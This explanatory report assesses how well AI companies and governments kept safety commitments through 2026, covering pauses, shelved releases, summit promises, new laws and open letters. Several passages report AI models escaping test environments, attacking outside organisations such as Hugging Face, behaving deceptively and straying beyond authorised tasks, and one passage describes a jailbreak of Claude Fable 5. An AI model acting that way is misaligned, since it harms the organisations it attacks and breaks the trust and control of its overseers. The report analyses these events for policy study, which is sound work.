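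OpenAI has also adopted a new internal rule for pausing. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is much more precise than the promise about Critical models, but outsiders will not normally know when an alert occurs or whether staff follow the rule.

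### The incident and the ignored warnings

Many security experts welcomed the Astra pause, but the main criticism was that it came too late. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards and "they didn't do it themselves". He wanted outside oversight. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement.

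The New York Times then reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months before the July incident. In emails the newspaper saw, the employees wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republished the report, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

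OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's (2026) *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary of the report. He added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's own technical review also found missed warning signs.

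This is strong evidence that OpenAI had not been careful enough before July. It is weaker evidence on whether the company kept its promise about Critical models, because the models in the incident were not rated Critical. But OpenAI had also promised safeguards for models at the High level, including protection against misaligned models when it used them widely inside the company. It later admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing that used tools. It also said that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to these tests, would have prevented the incident. It is unclear whether the tests counted as wide internal use under the framework.

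The incident also makes it hard to tell how much difference the promise made. Even without a published framework, OpenAI had strong reasons to improve its security in August, including the risk of another embarrassing attack, so the two-week pause probably would have happened.

The framework seems to have made more difference to Astra itself. OpenAI already had a definition of Critical, tested the model against it, and announced the result within a day of reaching it. Without the framework, OpenAI might have improved its security but not singled out Astra or told the public why. Constantin reports that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

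Anthropic's models had also attacked outside organisations during tests, but Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This difference between the companies is only weak evidence that OpenAI's framework had an effect, since OpenAI also had more incidents and faced more scrutiny.

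### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI announced its plans for Astra on 1 September, it wrote that developing such models required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

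OpenAI shelved a new model it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

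This decision is in some ways better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over its own test results and the reported problems concerned this particular model. However, the July incident may have made the company more cautious, and the public could not check the results or how far the model fell short.

How much OpenAI gave up is also hard to judge. It lost an autumn release but could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The decision would have been much harder for a company with no other competitive model to sell.

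### Anthropic's stricter safeguards in 2025

Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had passed this threshold, the policy required the company to act as though it had.

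Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous, but it could no longer rule it out. It activated the safeguards on 22 May, the day it released the model. They included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests about these weapons. Anthropic had prepared them in advance, so it did not need to delay the release. Constantin says OpenAI's later response to Astra resembled this decision.

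Anthropic's filters use extra computing and can block harmless questions by mistake, though the company said users should see refusals only on a very narrow range of topics. Anthropic activated the safeguards it had promised, but it drew more serious criticism for removing protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard just before it had to meet that standard.

OpenAI took similar precautions over biology the following month, June 2025. It says that as its models approached the High threshold, it described plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. Preparing early is less dramatic than a pause and cheaper for the company.

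### OpenAI's 20% for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, not what it would buy later, so it was more limited than people often remember. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's computing power had then grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total.

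The promise set no timetable for handing over the computing power, which the team needed to do its work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led it with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that he called for a change of culture at the company. Later that month, Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

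The team's closure was part of a wider loss of staff. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI remained at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, thought people were individually giving up.

That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as a promise to give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This could be a larger amount, but it could also include work OpenAI needed to do before selling any product, such as testing and filtering. The new wording made the promise harder to check because the company could decide what counted as safety. OpenAI has never published figures showing whether it met either version.

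The fairest classification is that OpenAI rewrote the promise before it fell due, after reportedly failing to provide the computing power in the first year. OpenAI could argue that the deadline has not passed, since the original four years run until July 2027, but that is not very convincing because the team that was supposed to use the computing power no longer exists.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

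In its White House commitments, Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one. About three weeks later, on 16 April, it published a short model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results).

Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model, and complained that the card contained too little about tests for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

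Google partly kept its promise to the White House. The promise set no deadline for each report, so Google's defence has some basis. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk to them. The delay is also surprising because publishing a report takes little effort compared with stopping a training run, especially if the company has already done the tests.

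### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misalignment that the company's own framework required, and that it had therefore broken California's law on safety frameworks.

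The dispute is about how to read one table in the *Preparedness Framework*. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. In the risk column, OpenAI says such a model could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

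The Midas Project understood the safeguards to be required for every model rated High for cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. It called the wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because the column for safeguards does not include the condition about autonomy. That reading also predates the release. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since the description of the risk helps explain why the safeguards are there.

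The disagreement looked more important after July, when OpenAI's models caused serious harm by acting outside their instructions. OpenAI had interpreted an unclear rule about the same general danger in the way that required less of the company. The incident involved later models, though, so the disputed safeguards might not have prevented it.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The cases here are a poor measure of how often companies keep their promises, since they drew attention by being unusual. Journalists write about a paused training run or a missing safety report, but seldom about a company that completes a routine test on time.

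For example, suppose companies keep 90 of 100 promises, and the public hears about 10% of the kept promises and 80% of the broken ones. The public would then know of nine kept promises and eight broken ones, so the apparent rate of follow-through would be 9/17, or 53%, when the true rate is 90%.

The bias can also make companies look better than they are. OpenAI announced the Astra pause itself, but the employees' warnings became public only because reporters saw the emails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies kept 90 promises and broke 10. If the public heard about half of the kept promises and only one of the broken ones, companies would appear to have kept 98% of their promises (45 of 46) instead of 90%. Nobody knows which kind of bias is stronger, and the answer probably differs between promises that outsiders can check and those they can't.

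OpenAI mostly kept a promise about Astra that took a lot of effort, while Google was late on one that took little, so the effort required does not explain the outcomes in any simple way either.

| Promise or decision | Cost to the company | What outsiders could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical level | High, with delayed training and continuing monitoring costs | Company announcements, but not the paused work itself | Done or partly done, depending on when it fell due |
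| OpenAI: hold back GPT-6.1 Astra if safeguards fell short | A missed release, with another strong model still on sale | The missing release, but not the full test results | Done |
| Anthropic: activate ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate, with extra filters and security | The announced safeguards, but not all the security measures | Done, after Anthropic loosened the security standard |
| OpenAI: give alignment research 20% of its computing power | High, because chips were scarce | Very little apart from accounts by staff | Rewritten, and reportedly unmet in the first year |
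| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Whether the report existed and what it contained | Partly done, about three weeks after release |
| OpenAI: protect against misalignment in GPT-5.3-Codex | Unknown | The framework's wording and OpenAI's explanation | Disputed |

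## What governments did after summits and after the incidents of 2026

Governments have kept most of the AI summit promises that called for a report, a new office or another meeting. They missed the February 2025 deadline for proposing shared limits on severe risk, the promise most relevant to dangerous models. In June 2026 the US government took only three days to force a newly released model offline, using powers it already had. Congress had enacted none of its main proposals on advanced AI by 4 December.

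### What came of the summit declarations

Most sentences in the four summit declarations describe hopes or shared values, so nobody could check whether a government had acted on them. The table lists the promises that outsiders can check, with the same outcome categories used for companies.

| Promise | Where governments made it | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | South Korea and Britain co-chaired a summit in May 2024 | Done |
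| Support an international scientific report | Bletchley chair's statement on science | Interim version in May 2024, full version in January 2025 | Done |
| Invest in public testing of AI | Bletchley testing statement | Britain, the US and several others opened institutes | Done by several |
| Test new models before and after release | Bletchley testing statement | Institutes tested some models, with the companies' consent | Partly done |
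| Share test results with other countries | Bletchley testing statement | Britain and the US ran some joint tests in 2024 | Partly done, with little public evidence |
| Build an international network for AI safety science | Seoul leaders' statement of intent | The network first met in November 2024 | Done |
| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Seoul ministers' statement | Governments published no joint proposal | Not done |
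| Start a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Paris statement | The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025 | Done |

The scientific report is the clearest success. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), and Yoshua Bengio led the work. Ministers in Seoul looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit, and it came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days ahead. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The summits probably made a difference here, since it is hard to see who else would have got so many governments to support one report.

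Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's first milestone for the institute was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. It met that milestone, testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. The US opened its own institute, and later that year the two jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

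In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The new names reflect a change in priorities, but both bodies kept testing models, so the promise should not be counted as abandoned.

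### Testing before release

At Bletchley, governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders test advanced models before and after release. They did not promise to test every model, and they left each country to follow its own laws. In Britain and the US, that meant companies could choose whether to provide a model for testing and for how long.

Testing models with the government before release can still miss a lot, as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. Anthropic had worked with the US government on such testing for nearly two years. But according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic then promised officials "expanded early access" to its models and their safeguards, which suggests that officials had previously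 seen less than they wanted.

The earlier tests were not necessarily poor. CAISI researchers examined both the original and improved safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Testing cannot find every weakness, and an institute with a few weeks is less likely to find one than thousands of users are.

### The missing risk thresholds

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU described dangers including models that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

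That promise is hedged. The UK Government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made it sound firmer by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". An assessment based on the press release would therefore score a stronger promise than the one the ministers made.

Governments did not publicly meet even the weaker version of the commitment. The Paris text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website contains no thresholds or proposals for any. Its signatories commend the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, but companies that wanted guidance from governments by February 2025 did not get it. They set their own thresholds, many of them vague, in the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

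Governments kept some promises but not this one, probably because a shared threshold would have committed them, at least politically, to treating some of their own companies' models as too dangerous to release. By contrast, countries can support a scientific report while disagreeing about what to do with its findings.

### Who signed, and who declined

| Summit | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
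| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None among the leading AI powers |

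Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris. Baroness Twycross, a minister, explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025) added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. DW reported the same objections from the prime minister's spokesman at the time, and noted that the British government was less forthcoming than the American one.

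A year later Britain and the US both endorsed a weaker text. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". On security, the signatories agree that "deepening our understanding" is important. They mostly "take note" of platforms and guiding principles that others have prepared. Britain's endorsement suggests that a lack of practical clarity was not its only objection to the Paris text.

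That copy lists 89 endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91. Either count is the highest of the four summits, though this declaration commits its signatories to the least. China and Russia both endorsed it. A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that governments intend to do anything in particular.

### Britain's postponed AI bill

Britain's Labour Party promised voters in its 2024 manifesto that it would introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

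More than 28 months later, Britain still had no such bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026). Burnham plans to seek them during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out the aims, which include human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents.

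The government seems to have changed its promise, not just delayed the bill, because the timing now depends on countries that never made the promise. The Seoul ministers' attempt at shared thresholds is not an encouraging precedent. A defender of the government could still say that the bill is only late, since the manifesto gave no date.

### How the G7 Research Group scores promises

Researchers have scored other government promises for much longer. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, do what their leaders promise at summits. Volunteer analysts choose the commitments they consider priorities and search public documents and news reports for action on each. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or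 acting against the commitment. The group then converts the average to a percentage:

(average score + 1) / 2

The latest full report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. It assesses compliance with 20 of the summit's 148 commitments up to 1 June 2026. The average compliance score was +0.61, or 80%. The EU scored highest at 95%, the US scored 73%, and Japan scored lowest at 65%.

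The G7's 80% compliance score includes half credit for partial compliance. The seven countries and the EU received 160 scores: 106 for full compliance, 45 for partial and nine for failure. If only full compliance counted, the result would be 66%. The 80% can't be compared directly with the 53% that companies averaged on their White House promises, because the companies received no half points.

The choice of commitments is a larger problem for anyone interested in AI safety. Two of the twenty are about AI, and each scored 88%. Leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Governments that want economic growth have good reasons to do both anyway.

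John Kirton, who directs the group's work, reports higher figures that have the same limitation. His *G7 AI Governance* (2025) gives average compliance of 92% on AI commitments since 2018 and concludes that what leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home". That average comes from four assessments, although G7 leaders made 57 AI commitments between 2018 and 2024. The 2018 assessment covered a commitment on retraining workers, and the 2019 assessment covered one on exploring ways to share research. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) again covers a commitment on AI for work.

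Kirton's later article, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), puts compliance with the 2025 commitments on AI, quantum computing and digital technology at 91%. This matches the compliance report's average for six commitments, four of which concern quantum technology or access to digital services. Scott's *G7 France* covers a longer period and reports average compliance of 74% across 22 digital commitments. Britain has the highest average, at 90%, and Italy the lowest, at 51%.

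These scores show that G7 governments usually follow up on modest promises that suit them, but they give almost no information about whether those governments would restrict a profitable technology. Kirton counts only eight Kananaskis AI commitments that recognise any risk, compared with 21 of the 24 made in 2018. Future reports will therefore have few safety promises to score unless leaders make more.

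### How company promises became law

Legislators have made several voluntary promises compulsory. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all build on the safety frameworks that companies had created for themselves.

| Law | What it shares with company promises | What it adds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Testing for severe risks; under the code, a safety framework with levels of risk | Reports to the EU's AI Office; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
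| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, a new state office, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, which it would otherwise have to show by other means. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company must define levels of risk for its models and decide in advance which are acceptable, which is close to what companies promised at the Seoul summit. The company still proposes the levels, but the AI Office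 can question them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can now seek a fine if they don't. Developers must also publish their reasons for any significant revision within 30 days, much as companies had agreed to do in Seoul. The state did not set the thresholds in these frameworks or require anyone to pause.

This gives companies a reason to promise less, because every commitment they add to their legal framework is another they could violate. Anthropic's thin California framework, which it keeps separate from its main policy, is consistent with that incentive. New York's legislators copied enough of California's approach that companies will probably have the same incentive there from 2027.

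The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, and Article 50 of the EU AI Act made marking such content a legal duty from 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted its final guidelines on 20 July, and that a separate code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply.

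Legislators, like companies, can revise a promise before it is due. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. Six days before they did, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products covered by EU safety laws until August 2028. Alongside these delays, the amendment clarified the AI Office's enforcement powers and banned AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

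No regulator appears to have fined an AI company under any of these rules on advanced models by early December 2026. New York could not, because its law had not yet taken effect, and the EU had been able to impose fines for only four months. California had been able to all year. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the state's SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, but no public penalty followed.

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests another reason why enforcement may be rare. Most people would call it a loss of control, but SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that costs a company money and embarrasses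 it could easily meet neither definition.

### The Commerce Department's order on Claude Fable 5

The strongest government action of 2026 was a Commerce Department order to Anthropic that came from neither a summit nor a new AI law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted organisations working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the US. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

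The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. The law allows the department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to cover foreigners everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* also describes the measure as the first known use of its kind.

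Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about whether the danger justified the export controls. The method that Amazon's researchers reported got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities was also a problem and had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

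The order remains secret, which makes it hard to judge between them. Anthropic's tests, if accurate, strongly suggest that this bypass added little to what attackers could already do, but they don't show whether officials were right to worry about what else it might lead to. Just Security's lawyers also note that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect that the government was singling the company out.

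Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* gives the same start and end dates for the order. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

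The order also led to new voluntary commitments. Besides early access, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and help draft a common standard for the industry. It gave no amounts or deadlines for these promises, so they will be as hard to score as the White House promises of 2023. Anthropic itself asked for more than voluntary commitments, calling for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to its competitors.

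Few people could have predicted from the administration's declared policy that it would order a ban three days after a product launch. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the previous government's export rule on AI, which it said would have stifled innovation. Ten days before the ban, the president had signed an executive order praising the removal of bureaucratic constraints on AI developers.

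### Government reactions in 2026

The table counts the days from an event to the government's reaction. For later reactions, it counts from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That date is a shared starting point for comparison, and the disclosure did not necessarily cause every later reaction.

| Event | Government reaction | Days elapsed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, April | US executive order on AI innovation and security, 2 June | 33 to 62 | On federal agencies |
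| Same event | US Treasury opens Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, 14 July | 75 to 104 | No known duty on AI companies |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, 9 June | Commerce Department restricts access, 12 June | 3 | Yes |
| Commerce Department's order, 12 June | Department lifts it after new safeguards, 30 June | 18 | Ended a binding order |
| Same order | Bloomberg reports a Treasury-backed proposal for an independent regulator, 17 July | 35 | No, a proposal |
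| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, 21 July | US and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents, September | 42 to 71 | No |
| Same disclosure | Opponents block a US bill for mandatory review of AI models, 29 September | 70 | No, it did not pass |
| Same disclosure | Britain calls for an international agreement on human control of AI, 30 November | 132 | No |
| Same disclosure | Three major proposals are before Congress, 4 December | 136 so far | Not yet |

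The Gold Eagle clearinghouse was a fairly direct response to AI finding software flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. It checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and speeds up the fixes. Faegre Drinker notes that neither the executive order nor the announcement mentions the 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information. Some companies may hesitate to take part without that protection.

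The proposal for an independent regulator resembles one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published three days before the Bloomberg report. Both draw on the example of FINRA, the body that American brokerage firms pay to supervise them. Hassabis cited the emergency restrictions on Anthropic as a reason to have predictable procedures. His version would start with voluntary tests, which might later become a condition for releasing a model in the US.

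The talks between the US and China are the least certain entry in the table. Axios reported the dialogue in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and President Trump said afterwards that they agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. A channel for reporting incidents could be valuable in an emergency, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone uses it.

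*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the three proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and it is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

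### Whether existing powers are faster than new laws

The events of 2026 suggest that executive action is much faster than legislation. The Commerce Department acted in three days and the president within about two months. California passed a law on advanced models almost 20 months after a state senator introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill, in February 2024. The governor vetoed SB 1047 that September. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later.

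New York is a closer comparison, though on a different subject. In June 2026 the legislature passed a bill covering data centres of 20 megawatts or more. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul responded to the same complaint with a narrower executive order, which stopped new permits for a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. At the start of August she had still not signed the stricter bill.

Some of this difference comes from how people choose the cases. An executive action usually becomes public only once an official has taken it, so a table leaves out the ones that officials considered for months and dropped. Bills are public from the day they are introduced, so all their delays are visible. Averaging only the bills that passed would introduce the opposite error, because it would leave out Britain's missing bill and every proposal still waiting in Congress.

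Existing powers also help only if they cover the problem. The June order followed a bypass with no known victims. The July incidents were worse because they harmed real organisations, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have received a comparable order over them. Export controls restrict who may use a model, so they would have done little about models, one of them unreleased, that escaped during companies' own tests. The US also had no law that clearly gave an official the power to stop such tests.

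The June order was also easy to undo because the government issued it quickly. It lasted 18 days, applied only to Anthropic and left no published standard, so other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak would have to be for the government to act against them.

A statute could supply that standard, but it might not apply right away. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it on 4 December 2026, those measures would have begun to apply in June 2028, almost two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

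## What happened after open letters

None of the main requests in the major open letters on AI has yet been met in full. Smaller changes followed almost every letter, but for only a few is there direct evidence that the letter contributed. The table gives each letter's result as of 5 December 2026.

| Letter | Main request | Lesser change that followed | Evidence that the letter contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
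| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Not met | Governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules | Weak, because the talks began before the letter |
| Six-month pause, March 2023 | Not met | Summits, a US executive order and EU rules | Some, because European lawmakers responded to it directly |
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Too vague to score | Heads of government spoke about extinction | Strong for the speeches, weak for policy |
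| Right to warn, June 2024 | Partly met | California protected some whistleblowers | Weak, because an earlier bill had similar protections |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Not met, with 26 days left | UN officials made similar appeals | Weak |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Not met | A bill in the US Congress | Weak |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not met so far | Policy proposals and more disclosure by companies | Strong for some proposals, mixed for the companies |

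### Autonomous weapons

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which AI and robotics researchers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but more than eleven years later there is no ban.

On 21 November 2026 the members of a UN arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed to spend the next two years working on new rules, but left open whether these would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). A diplomat who wanted new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". All 128 members have to agree on a text, so any one country can block it.

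The treaty's members agreed in 2013 to hold these talks and first met in May 2014, more than a year before the letter, so the letter cannot have started them. It may have helped keep attention on the subject, and the Future of Life Institute kept working on it. In September 2026 the institute cosponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations on a binding treaty to begin that November. But nobody can say how much the researchers added, because the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross were asking for much the same thing, and alarm was growing about the use of these weapons in Ukraine and Sudan.

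### The six-month pause

No lab announced a pause after the March 2023 pause letter, and no government imposed one. A year later, the letter's organiser, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

OpenAI did part of what the signatories wanted. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. This seems to have been OpenAI's plan anyway, so the letter probably had no effect on it. Google, by contrast, announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model.

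Several lesser changes followed within a year. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, so the letter could only have influenced later drafts. There is some evidence that it did. In April 2023 a group of European Parliament members working on the act replied publicly to the letter. They shared some of its concerns, promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a global summit. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

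In September 2023, Aguirre told Axios, for its article *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, that the British summit was now the best chance of slowing AI down. He also hoped the US would pass legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no such law that year.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter, so changes that followed the letter may be partly or wholly due to GPT-4. The model alarmed some of the signatories, and it would have alarmed voters and officials even without a letter.

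Opinion polls show how large the problem is. The Pew Research Center (2023), in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, reported the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI. It was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. A supporter of the letter could point to a rise of 14 percentage points, but the rise has at least two parts:

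14 points = effect of the letter + effect of everything else

In those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman testified to the Senate, and researchers issued a second famous warning. The polls measure only the combined effect. The letter could have caused most of the 14-point change or none of it, and its effect could even have been negative if it made people who were worried look foolish.

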